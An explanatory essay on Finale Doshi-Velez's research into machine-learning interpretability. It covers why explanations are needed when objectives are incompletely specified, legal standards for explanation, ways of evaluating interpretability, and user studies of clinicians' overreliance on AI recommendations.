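# Finale Doshi-Velez on what interpretability can and cannot deliver

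## When does an AI system need to be interpretable?

Finale Doshi-Velez is a professor of computer science at Harvard, where she leads a lab that develops machine-learning methods for medicine and studies how people use them to make decisions. Her web page describes AI support as almost always one part of a larger task. In her example, software can find patterns in the data from a wearable device, but it cannot sleep for the wearer. Much of her work concerns interpretability, which is roughly whether people can understand what an AI system does.

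A machine-learning system works from a rule it extracts from examples. That rule can consist of millions of numbers, and a person who reads them will not learn why the system turned down a loan application or chose one drug over another. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain a system, or present it, in terms a human can understand, but concedes that explanation itself has no formal definition. Later that year, *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gave a working definition of an explanation as a description a person can follow of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. It should let an observer tell how far a given input influenced the result. Everyday usage is broader, since people also "explain" gravity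 or how to bake a cake by laying out general rules. Interpretability covers both accounts of single decisions, which researchers call local explanations, and accounts of a model's general patterns, which they call global explanations.

### The argument from incompleteness

People want more from an AI system than accurate predictions. They also want it to be safe and not to discriminate, for example. Accuracy is easy to score, but no one can list every test that a semi-autonomous car would have to pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Engineers can optimise and test only what they have written down. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this an incompleteness in the formalisation of the problem, and argue that it creates the need for interpretability. A person who can see the system's reasoning can check it against concerns that the objective and the tests leave out.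 They claim only that explanations are "one of ways" to make the effects of such gaps visible. Where researchers have managed to formalise a criterion, as they have in parts of fairness and privacy, rigorous work has gone ahead without interpretability.

The paper gives five scenarios. The first is scientific work, where the goal is knowledge. Nobody can state that goal completely enough to optimise it, so scientists ask for explanations that they can turn into knowledge. The second is safety, where engineers cannot test a system completely because it has too many possible inputs and outputs, and they may also be unable to flag every bad output. The third is ethics. A lender's idea of a fair classifier may be too abstract to encode, and even a lender who encodes protections for particular groups may overlook other biases. For example, no one set out to build gender bias into word embeddings,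 the numerical representations of words that software learns from text, and people noticed it afterwards. The fourth is mismatched objectives, where the system optimises a stand-in for the real goal. For example, an automotive engineer may study data on engine failures when her real goal is a better car.

The last scenario, a trade-off between two well-defined goals such as privacy and prediction quality, fits the argument less well. The only unknown is how much of one goal must be given up to get more of the other. A measured curve showing how much accuracy falls as privacy increases would help the person who has to choose, even if it didn't explain the model.

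Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that no explanation is necessary when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied a problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The ad server example is less convincing now. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, list the targeting of news and ads among the areas where the public has not yet agreed on what to allow. People designing a system can misjudge whether its consequences are significant.

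The paper uses missile tracking to distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. When a tracking system combines several readings into one estimate of a missile's position, the estimate may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason about it formally. A small data set or a poor sensor produces this kind of quantified variance, whereas incompleteness produces a bias of unknown size because the calculation leaves out a relevant consideration.

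### A drug that patients stop taking

One example of mismatched objectives in the paper is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will take the drug. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention this case in only one clause, so the details and numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose developers train the system on records from a trial in which nurses watched patients take every dose. The system predicts how far each drug will lower a patient's cholesterol and recommends the one with the largest predicted drop. Drug A lowers it by 50 percent and drug B by 40, so the system recommends A. Outside the trial, drug A gives many people muscle pain and they take it on only half the days, while they take B on nine days out of ten. If the benefit is proportional to the doses taken, A now lowers cholesterol by 25 percent and B by 36, so the system has recommended the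 worse drug. A test on held-out trial records would not expose the mistake, since those patients took every dose too. An error bar would not expose it either. The system might predict a drop of 50 percent plus or minus 2, and a larger trial might shrink that to plus or minus 1, but both ranges assume that the patient takes every dose.

Suppose the doctor now gets an explanation that lists the factors the model uses, ordered by weight: starting cholesterol, age, liver function, other prescriptions. Every item is medically sensible, but the important finding is that nothing on the list concerns adherence, such as missed refills or side effects that made a patient give up an earlier drug. The doctor needs a global explanation to conclude that the model never uses adherence, because a local one may omit a factor that made no difference to one patient.

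Someone still has to notice the problem. A physician or pharmacist who has seen patients stop taking such drugs probably would, and the patient might too. A statistician checking the list for errors could approve it, since nothing on it is wrong.

The doctor can then prescribe B to her patient. The developers can add refill records to the inputs and replace the target with cholesterol measured in ordinary practice some months after the prescription. This makes adherence part of the objective, so an ordinary metric can track it. The explanation is then no longer needed for that particular gap, which is consistent with what Doshi-Velez and Kim say about fairness and privacy, where the need lasts until the criterion is formalized.

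### Judging an explanation without a written criterion

An explanation is hard to check when nobody can state the criterion to check it against. If the reader has a standard good enough to judge by, someone could write it down and test the system directly, and if she has none, her check is meaningless.

Doshi-Velez and Kim do not pose the dilemma in this form, but a good reply to it is that recognising a violation is much easier than listing all violations in advance. The doctor could not have listed everything a prescribing system ought to consider, yet she sees that adherence is missing. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention a surgeon who refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon. Hospitals presumably have no rule against this, and nobody needs one to see that the reason is bad. Kim and Doshi-Velez supply part of the reply when they discuss post hoc methods, which explain a model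 that is already built. These methods are meant to expose all the relevant factors, including those nobody asked about, so people can discover flaws they were not looking for. In their example, an image model is supposed to detect a cash machine, but the explanation highlights pixels on the person standing in front of it.

But this reply works only if a reader recognises the gap. A reader who finds nothing wrong may even come away more confident than before. Kim and Doshi-Velez describe something similar happening to researchers with saliency maps, which are pictures meant to show which parts of an image drove a prediction. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that many saliency methods produce similar maps for a trained network and for one that makes random predictions. Kim and Doshi-Velez partly attribute the delay in noticing this to confirmation bias, since the maps showed what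 people expected to see. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also warn that a person may reject the better decision in favour of one with a more appealing explanation.

In *Response to Request for Information and Comment*, Doshi-Velez (2021) told US bank regulators that any explanation of a sufficiently complex model is partial. Designers must therefore decide beforehand which parts of the system to expose for which kinds of error. An explanation might show which features mattered but not how they interact. Designers can overlook something when they choose what to show, just as they can when they specify the problem. A developer who never thought of adherence may also design a display that shows only the four most heavily weighted clinical factors, and the doctor will assume adherence was left out for lack of space. Only experiments with people can show how often readers notice such gaps.

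### Explanation in law

Doshi-Velez and her co-authors turned to law because people disagree about when someone morally owes an explanation, but they can at least establish what the law requires. The 2017 legal paper came out of more than a dozen meetings of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, convened through Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. In the center's announcement, Doshi-Velez calls explanation "one tool" for holding AI systems accountable.

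According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently or two different cases came out alike. They also find that society thinks a decision-maker owes an explanation under three conditions. The decision must affect someone else, there must be value in knowing that it was mistaken, and there must be some reason to suspect a mistake. A client whose adviser has lost her money may be entitled to an explanation. A casino is not entitled to one from a gambler who wins at roulette, because it has no recourse and would learn nothing it could use. The conditions are matters of degree, so a strong suspicion of a mistake can justify demanding an explanation even when the harm is minor.

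In practice, US law requires explanations only in some situations. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries its design causes, whatever its reasons for the design. Couples once had to prove adultery or abuse to get a divorce, but California changed its law in 1969, and every state now allows divorce without such proof.

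Explaining a decision does not require full transparency. A court need not know how bits flowed through a machine, just as it does not ask how signals travelled through a witness's neurons. To find out whether race influenced a loan decision, an auditor can submit the same application again with only the race changed. Doshi-Velez and colleagues state the general requirement formally. Let ŷ be the system's prediction for an input x, and let ỹ be the prediction of a simple, readable rule meant to explain it. The explanation is faithful if ỹ and ŷ agree at x and continue to agree under small changes to x. An auditor can count how often they disagree without inspecting the model's internals, so the company can keep its trade secrets.

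The method works only if the auditor knows which terms to ask about and the system has data from which to learn them. If no one recorded applicants' ages, no one can find out which other variables act as proxies for age. According to the paper, explanation should therefore be most straightforward where the relevant terms are known in advance. The paper also recommends explanation for problems that are "incompletely specified", and these two claims are in tension. An auditor who changes the race on a loan form already knows to ask about race, but the doctor with the cholesterol system needed an explanation that would prompt the question in the first place. An explanation can be faithful in the formal sense without doing that.

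Explanations also cost money and sometimes reduce accuracy. A company that had to make its toaster explain why the bread is ready might drop the feature. But a slightly less accurate loan system may be worth having if people can verify that it does not discriminate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, AI systems meet the standard of explanation that the law applies to humans.

### Other ways to hold a system accountable

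The legal paper names two alternatives to explanation. People can rely on proof when they can formalise both the problem and the solution, as they do with encryption. They can rely on statistics when they can formalise the outcomes and are able to wait for some bad ones to occur. For example, an automatic landing system might earn trust by having fewer safety incidents than human pilots. Kim and Doshi-Velez extend this into a list of five methods for accountability, which they take to mean the ability to determine whether a system behaves as promised.

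| Method | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about data, process and code | Clues to likely faults, such as a face detector whose training images were mostly of pale faces | A clue is no proof; code may run to millions of lines and expose trade secrets |
| Interpretable models | The explanation is the model itself, so nothing is hidden | Weaker than neural networks in some fields, such as computer vision; a company may have to keep its existing model |
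| Post hoc inspection | Discovery of unexpected flaws, often without access to the internals | Confirmation bias; an account of one prediction may say little about the whole |
| Measured performance, before and after release | Evidence that a problem exists, including small errors that add up | Someone must generally choose the measurements in advance; they may not show the cause |
| Properties guaranteed by design | Certainty under stated assumptions, for example that a higher income always raises a credit score | The assumptions often fail in real settings |

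Measurement and guarantees do not require anyone to understand the model, which is a great advantage for systems that make thousands of decisions a day. But someone must first specify the criterion. Kim and Doshi-Velez regard choosing it as a moral decision for the public and its representatives, and observe that AI systems are "forcing us to quantify our values".

Her advice to regulators makes the same distinction. In 2021 five US financial agencies, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), asked for comments on banks' use of AI. They had defined explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. Doshi-Velez and her lab proposed a more practical definition, in which an explanation is any information about the AI that enables users to make the decision they are trying to make. By that definition, a regulator judging whether a lending model is safe overall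 may need very different information from a rejected applicant disputing one refusal. The lab wanted explanations where no simple, reliable metric exists. It considered them unnecessary where the underlying system is well understood, where the training data are sound and the conditions of use will not change, or where another metric serves the purpose.

For the part that people can specify, the lab asked for continuous monitoring and regular outside audits, with a warning like a car's "Check Engine" light so that models do not "fail silently". Drivers don't need to understand their engines, but ignoring the light is negligent. Banks might also keep a simpler model in reserve in case the main one malfunctions. In its letter, the lab acknowledged that engineers know exactly which conditions should switch on an engine light, but nobody knows this for fairness. Aggregate statistics can reveal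 possible problems in a bank's lending, but they cannot establish whether the bank wronged a particular applicant.

Three years later, she still saw the lack of a written criterion as the main obstacle. In a 2024 interview for The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions*, she said that regulations require developers to make a system "fair" or "unbiased" and its data "representative", and asked, "How do you measure that?" She called this "the big gap currently". Asked how important it is to know what happens inside a black box, she said that this raises another question, "What should the system even be doing?" She worried in particular about "boring AIs", her term for the tools that decide on credit or housing benefits, and repeated that such systems need constant monitoring.

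With language models, the criterion can change from one user to the next. Doshi-Velez and her Harvard colleague Glassman, who studies human-computer interaction, made this point to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, in *Comment of Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena L. Glassman* (2024). One doctor wants a summary of a patient's record to spot chronic conditions, and another wants it to check for adverse effects of a new treatment. Each may not fully understand her own goal at the outset. Tests before release can therefore reveal faults but cannot justify confidence, and Doshi-Velez and Glassman judged the models "too big to interpret for global qualities". They proposed moving part of the checking to the moment of use. A summarising tool could, for instance, also summarise what it had left out, since a reader can skip an irrelevant sentence but can't tell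 that a drug interaction has been omitted. They acknowledged that this second summary may also be wrong while sounding confident. For languages and cultures, they wanted marginalised communities to write the benchmarks themselves, which at least lets people who would recognise a violation set the criterion.

Some decisions will never have a metric. In April 2025 Doshi-Velez and the lawyer Mason Kortz gave a talk at the Berkman Klein Center on what they call normative decisions, such as whether an accident was due to negligence or whether the state should deport a particular person. *Denoising and Discretion* (2025), Harvard Law School's announcement of the talk, describes a conflict in what people want from these decisions. They want a human to consider the full context, but they don't want that human to be capricious. Doshi-Velez and Kortz think that prediction, which designers have assumed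 is what AI should help with, is the wrong kind of help for many decisions. No later measurement will show whether an official should have deported someone, in contrast to a blood test that eventually shows whether a patient's cholesterol fell, so developers cannot turn the missing criterion into a number the way they did with adherence.

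## How should an explanation be judged, and can one kind serve everyone?

In 2017, researchers who claimed that a model was interpretable usually supported the claim in one of two ways. Some showed that the system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and inferred that people must be able to interpret it. Others declared a type of model interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and wrote algorithms to find the best model of that type. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that both approaches rely on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They saw some value in this, since explanations are for people, and one that looks sensible to a person has passed a first test. But researchers cannot use that test to compare explanations, for example to tell whether two rule lists are equally easy to understand, or whether a model that uses few features is easier to follow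 than one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is. Suppose the developers of a hospital's software for suggesting diagnoses claim that a shallow decision tree helps doctors catch diagnostic errors. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction, and a shallow one reaches it after only a few questions.

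The cheapest level, functionally-grounded evaluation, uses no human subjects and scores the explanation by a formal proxy. The developers might show that a tree that asks at most three questions predicts almost as accurately as one that asks ten. They would learn that the hospital gives up little accuracy by using the smaller tree, but nothing about how doctors would use it. Treating depth as a measure of interpretability also assumes that someone has already shown, in experiments with people, that shallower trees are easier to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore think this level is most appropriate after such experiments, although they also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

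In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. The developers could recruit lay people, show them the tree and an invented patient, and ask what the tree predicts. They could also ask which of two trees is better, or what change to the patient would change the prediction. Lay people cost much less than doctors, and the experimenter can control how hard the task is. The results would show whether people can follow trees of this depth, and how quickly, but a doctor who can trace the path to a wrong diagnosis may still accept it.

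In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. Doctors would diagnose patients from real records, and some of the software's suggestions would be wrong. One group would see only the suggestion, another would also see the tree, and the developers would count the errors each group caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much a human-written explanation helps someone else do the same task. A colleague's two-line note might help doctors more than the tree does. Only this experiment tests the developers' claim, but it takes a lot of doctors' time, and a good result strictly applies only to the kind of patient and the software tested. Doshi-Velez's group later ran a study with clinicians choosing antidepressants.

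The evaluation should match the claim. A paper that offers a better algorithm for finding small trees doesn't need to involve doctors in its evaluation, because it claims only to optimise a proxy. If a paper claims to help doctors, it should test its method with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task. Doshi-Velez and Kim compare this with research on reliability, where critics would object to a paper that reported only accuracy.

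### Why needs might differ

Researchers cannot run a full experiment for every combination of explanation and task, so it matters how far results from one task apply to others. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected results to apply across tasks that share certain features, even when their subjects seem unrelated. For example, preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting inappropriate language on social media both require a fairly quick decision about one case. A biologist trying to understand a large molecular data set, by contrast, has a more abstract goal and may have days to pursue it.

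They suggested four features of a task that might matter. The reader may have a global question, such as which factors govern how galaxies form, or a local one, such as why a lender rejected a particular application. What the formal problem statement leaves out may also vary in kind and severity. Someone who is curious about how self-driving cars make decisions needs something different from an engineer with a list of sensor readings that could push the car 10 centimetres off the road. A person checking for "safe urban driving" without such a list falls in between. The reader's time and expertise matter too. A clinician already thinks of autism and ADHD as developmental conditions, so a single term can stand for both. Experts may prefer a larger model if it confirms facts they know, while a hospital ethicist may care only whether the decisions are ethical.

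Explanations also differ, starting with their basic units, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call cognitive chunks. A chunk may be a raw feature such as a blood pressure reading, a named concept such as "neurological disorder", or a prototype, meaning a typical example. The number of chunks presumably matters, but a prototype contains much more information than a feature, so five prototypes may be harder to handle than five features. Chunks can also have a structure, as when an explanation defines a new term and then uses it in its rules. They may combine monotonically, so that raising an input always pushes the prediction in the same direction, or in ways that are harder to follow. An explanation may also include uncertainty, and it is unclear how well people understand that. Doshi-Velez and Kim offered both lists as hypotheses.

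### A table of tasks and methods

To discover which features really matter, they imagined a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method of explanation. Each entry, M_ij, records how well people perform task i with method j. One entry might show how well a decision tree of depth less than four helps doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the US. They suggested analysing the table with matrix factorisation, a technique that recommendation systems use to predict which films a customer will like. In its usual form, it looks for an approximation

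M_ij ≈ u_i · v_j

where u_i is a short list of numbers describing what the task needs and v_j is a list of the same length describing what the method supplies. The dot means that one multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. All the numbers below are invented, and the entries could be the share of errors people catch.

| Task | Short tree, v = (0.8, 0.3) | Long report, v = (0.1, 0.9) | Similar past cases, v = (0.6, 0.6) |
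|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside alert, u = (0.9, 0.1) | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Molecular data, u = (0.2, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Moderating posts, u unknown | 0.67 | 0.17 | not tested |

The first entry is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Researchers have tried only two methods on moderating posts, but only u = (0.8, 0.1) fits both results, and it predicts a score of 0.54 for similar past cases. The algorithm does not name these numbers. Someone has to guess that the first one reflects time pressure, then test the guess, perhaps by imposing a time limit in a simplified task.

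One kind of explanation could serve everyone if a single positive number were enough to describe each task and a single number each method. The methods would then rank in the same order for every task, so the best explanation for one task would be the best for all. In the invented table, the short tree is best at the bedside and the long report is best for molecular data, so one number for each is not enough.

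Testing ten methods on ten tasks would require a hundred experiments in real applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for public repositories of real problems, linked to experts who had agreed to take part. No one seems to have built a table that people can consult to match methods to tasks. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which Doshi-Velez co-wrote, still described this matching as "a grand challenge". *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who used 16 different techniques just to score the influence of each input. Most had chosen a method because it was easy to implement, and fewer than a third cited rigorous research behind it.

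### Experiments with alien recipes

Her group began running the cheaper experiments. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They studied decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. Some participants were given rules about recipes for aliens and others rules about medicines for aliens, since nobody has prior knowledge of either. One rule might be that a grumpy alien wants dairy or vegetables when it is rainy. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble those a machine-learning system might produce.

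Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they worked out what the system would recommend. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right. Each person took part in only one of six experiments, which covered three kinds of complexity in each of the two domains. The researchers excluded people who failed the practice questions and six who took more than five minutes on a single question, which left 367 participants. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a conference paper on the same experiments, attributes the many exclusions to rules that the researchers had designed with expert users in mind.

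The table gives the estimated change in response time, counting only correct answers.

| Change to the rules | Range tested | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 lines | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2 to 5 terms | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 concepts | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 2 to 5 repetitions | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |
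| Concepts written out in the rules instead of named and defined separately | either form | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |

New concepts had the largest effect. Going from one new concept to five added more than 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about nine. The effect of repetition was not statistically significant in either domain. Lage and colleagues write that the effects of length were significant only for recipes, but their reported p-values suggest the effects were significant only for medicines.

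The result in the last row surprised the researchers, who had expected that naming a recurring combination of conditions would help by shortening the rules. Instead, people were slower, perhaps because they had to look up the definition and then find the rule that used it. More structure therefore does not necessarily make an explanation easier, although a name the reader already knows might work better than a new one.

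None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think any difficulty appeared as extra time because they had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiment on length, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of those for a simulation question with medicines, and less than a fifth with recipes. An auditor checking a lender for racial bias can resubmit an application, but a reader with only the explanation must work out the answer, and these participants often got it wrong.

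The trends held across tasks and domains. Of 21 effects that were significant in at least one domain, 19 clearly went in the same direction in both, and the other two were inconclusive in one domain. Counterfactual questions generally took longer than simulation, but the same kinds of complexity slowed people down in both tasks. Lage and colleagues conclude that explanations may share common design principles. This limits the claim that every task needs its own explanation. People writing rules for a recipe service or a drug adviser could start by introducing fewer new concepts, then shorten the rules, and worry much less about repetition.

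The limit is modest because the three tasks are closely related. Lage and colleagues think participants probably simulated the system first and then answered the verification or counterfactual question. The experiments also left out most of the features that Doshi-Velez and Kim expected to matter. They deliberately removed expertise by using aliens, asked only about single cases, and gave nobody days to study a model. The results suggest that people's needs don't change just because the subject matter does, but a biologist and a bedside doctor may still need different explanations.

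There is also some evidence that the best kind of explanation varies within a single task. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) used an algorithm to search for accurate decision trees that people could simulate quickly. The algorithm chose each new tree to test using the response times of the participants, who were machine-learning researchers. It settled on trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for data on poisonous mushrooms, but on trees with the fewest features for census data on income. A developer who had picked one of these measures in advance would have optimised the wrong thing for one of the data sets. The study had few participants, so this is only a hint. A 2024 survey of user studies, summarised in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), also concluded that there is no "one-fits-all" solution.

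### Properties that compete

Even for one reader with one task, an explanation cannot have every desirable property. Subhash and colleagues reviewed the mathematical definitions of these properties in the literature and grouped most of them under four headings. A faithful explanation captures how the model reaches its decision. A robust one stays much the same when the input changes slightly. A compact one takes little effort to understand. A homogeneous one is equally good for different groups of people, for example equally faithful for women and men.

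Faithfulness and compactness conflict whenever the model is too complicated to read, because an explanation that captured everything would be as complicated as the model. LIME, a popular post hoc method, handles this by fitting a simple model E to the complex model f around one input x. It chooses the E that minimises

L(E, f, x) + λ · Ω(E)

where L measures how badly E mimics f near x, Ω measures the complexity of E, and λ is a number that a person has to choose. A larger λ produces a shorter and less faithful explanation. Similarly, developers can make explanations more robust by averaging them over neighbouring inputs, but this may make them less faithful. In the extreme case, an explanation that never changes is perfectly robust and useless. Equalising faithfulness across groups can lower it overall.

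Which property to compromise on depends on the task. A loan applicant with a list of things to change needs every item to work, since she may spend months acting on one. A scientist studying how proteins interact would accept a longer list with some false leads, which she can weed out, to avoid missing a real one. Subhash and colleagues suggest using such properties to screen methods by computer before running experiments with people. That would make the table of tasks and methods much cheaper to fill in, provided someone had established which properties each task requires.

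They do not count plausibility as a property of a good explanation. If a faithful explanation makes a model look absurd, the problem is in the model, and the explanation has correctly revealed it. A reader who relies on "you'll know it when you see it" might reject that explanation.

### Are simple models enough?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already argued that "interpretability" covers several aims. Some researchers want it so that people will trust a model, others to find causes or check for fairness. A model may be called "transparent" because a person can work through it from start to finish, because each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, or because its training algorithm is well understood. A model can be transparent in one of these senses but not another. For example, mathematicians understand how linear models train, but if engineers have heavily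 processed the inputs, nobody may be able to say what a given weight means. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what a model optimises and what people care about. He also denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable in themselves, since a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep tree.

Lipton wants researchers to say which meaning of interpretability they intend. He thinks they can then show directly that a model is transparent, and he asks for evidence that an explanation achieves its objective mainly when the explanation is post hoc. Doshi-Velez and Kim want tests with people in both cases, and the decision-set experiments support their view. A person could work through every rule set in those experiments, so all of them were transparent in Lipton's strictest sense. But some took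 much longer than others, and even the researchers guessed wrong about the effect of named concepts.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. A post hoc explanation cannot match a complex model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Rudin also denies that accuracy generally requires complexity. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, relies on more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, it is matched in accuracy by three rules that predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone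 with more than three prior offences.

Rudin and Doshi-Velez agree that interpretability depends on the domain and has no all-purpose definition. Rudin's point about faithfulness also exposes a weakness in tests of readability, because participants can perfectly follow an explanation that misdescribes the model. The alien rules did not even come from a trained model. Using a simple model removes the problem of misdescription.

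It does not show that the model helps anyone. Rudin writes that an interpretable model usually has a form that makes it "useful to someone" or respects what experts know about the domain, but usefulness should be measured. A decision set with 5,000 rules belongs to the same class as one with five. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that a judge could see this directly if the model were transparent. The three rules ignore it too. A busy judge might not notice, just as a doctor might not notice that a prescribing system ignores adherence. The 2017 standard would require giving judges the rules and testing whether they notice.

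Researchers seldom run such tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, call for more of them in a 2026 position paper. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 76 percent demonstrated or discussed a practical effect of explanations, but only 11 percent included a user study. The language model agreed with the researchers on 88 percent of a small sample, and the survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The matching rule does not require a user study in every paper, but the gap between 76 and 11 percent suggests that many claims of usefulness go untested. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), which still sorts evaluations by the 2017 levels, cites a review with a similar result.

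Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a much lower figure of 0.7 percent, or 128 of 18,254 papers. This is probably an undercount, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", which is what many researchers call such an experiment. They estimate that even a tenfold error would raise the rate only to 7 percent. Of the 128 studies, thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many tested college students instead of the pilots or doctors the system was meant for. Many simply asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable.

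## Do explanations stop people from following wrong advice?

In *Effective AI Decision Support* (2026), a talk Boston University posted online in July, Doshi-Velez examines the usual argument for explaining an AI system to the person it advises, which is that someone who understands the model, or the part of it responsible for a decision, can make better choices about how to use it. She points out that this assumes developers can present the model or its most relevant parts, and that people will use that information to choose better. A short decision tree may satisfy the first assumption. The second concerns behaviour, and her group has tested it by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong. Researchers call following a wrong AI recommendation "overreliance".

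### Choosing antidepressants

Doctors often find an antidepressant by trial and error, and a third of patients are still not in remission after trying as many as four. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested whether AI recommendations would help. The team included Doshi-Velez and Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist who studies how people interact with computers. They analysed the choices of 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists.

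Each clinician chose a drug in 17 scenarios about invented patients. The descriptions mentioned an antidepressant that had already failed and a condition that made some others unsuitable. Five scenarios came without advice. In the other 12, the clinician saw a list of five drugs with one highlighted as the top recommendation. The researchers wrote these lists themselves instead of using a model's output, so that they could control the errors. A third of the top recommendations were deliberately poor choices.

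The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation at all
- a placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes
- a feature-based explanation, which listed four aspects of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction
- a heuristic-based explanation, which gave relevant rules of thumb from two experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia

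The placebo was meant to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of merely seeing one. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). A clinician's score for choosing a drug was the rating the specialists had most often given it for that patient.

| Explanation | Mean score with correct advice | Mean score with wrong advice |
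|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All four together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

The simulated system would have scored 0.667 on its own. Clinicians scored 0.357 without it and 0.356 with it, so there was no sign of complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' scores significantly, to 0.299. Correct advice seemed to raise them slightly, to 0.384, but that difference was not statistically significant. Correct advice was twice as common, so the two effects cancelled out.

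Clinicians scored lowest, 0.262, when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation. This was significantly different from their score without any advice, but not from the 0.298 they scored when wrong advice had no explanation, so the experiment does not show that the explanation made wrong advice more harmful. Jacobs and colleagues go somewhat too far when they write that explanations "can exacerbate issues of overreliance". Their data support only the weaker conclusion that no kind of explanation detectably protected clinicians from bad advice.

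Clinicians also ignored much of the good advice. They averaged 0.384 in scenarios with correct recommendations, where following every recommendation would have scored 1. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Clinicians were almost equally confident whether the advice was right, wrong or absent. They seem to have had trouble telling good recommendations from bad ones, which explanations are supposed to help with.

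These scores measure agreement with a panel of five specialists, all from the northeastern United States. They don't measure patient outcomes, because no patients took the drugs. Experienced psychiatrists' score of 0.357 may mean that they prescribed badly, or that the panel's opinion was one of several reasonable ones. The clinicians had no patient to question, and they could not combine drugs or suggest therapy. The study used real prescribers but only simulated their work, so it falls short of application-grounded evaluation. The participants may also not be typical of the profession, because the researchers recruited them through social media over two days, and a fifth claimed to be extremely familiar with machine learning.

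### Who follows wrong advice

Some people follow wrong advice much more often than others, so it might help to identify them and advise them differently. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea with another set of alien patients in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025). Members of the public had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible by applying rules to their symptoms. An AI recommended a medicine and gave one intermediate step of the reasoning. Its recommendation was the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and wrong the other 20 percent. Participants saw the advice either before answering or after giving a first answer, which they could then change.

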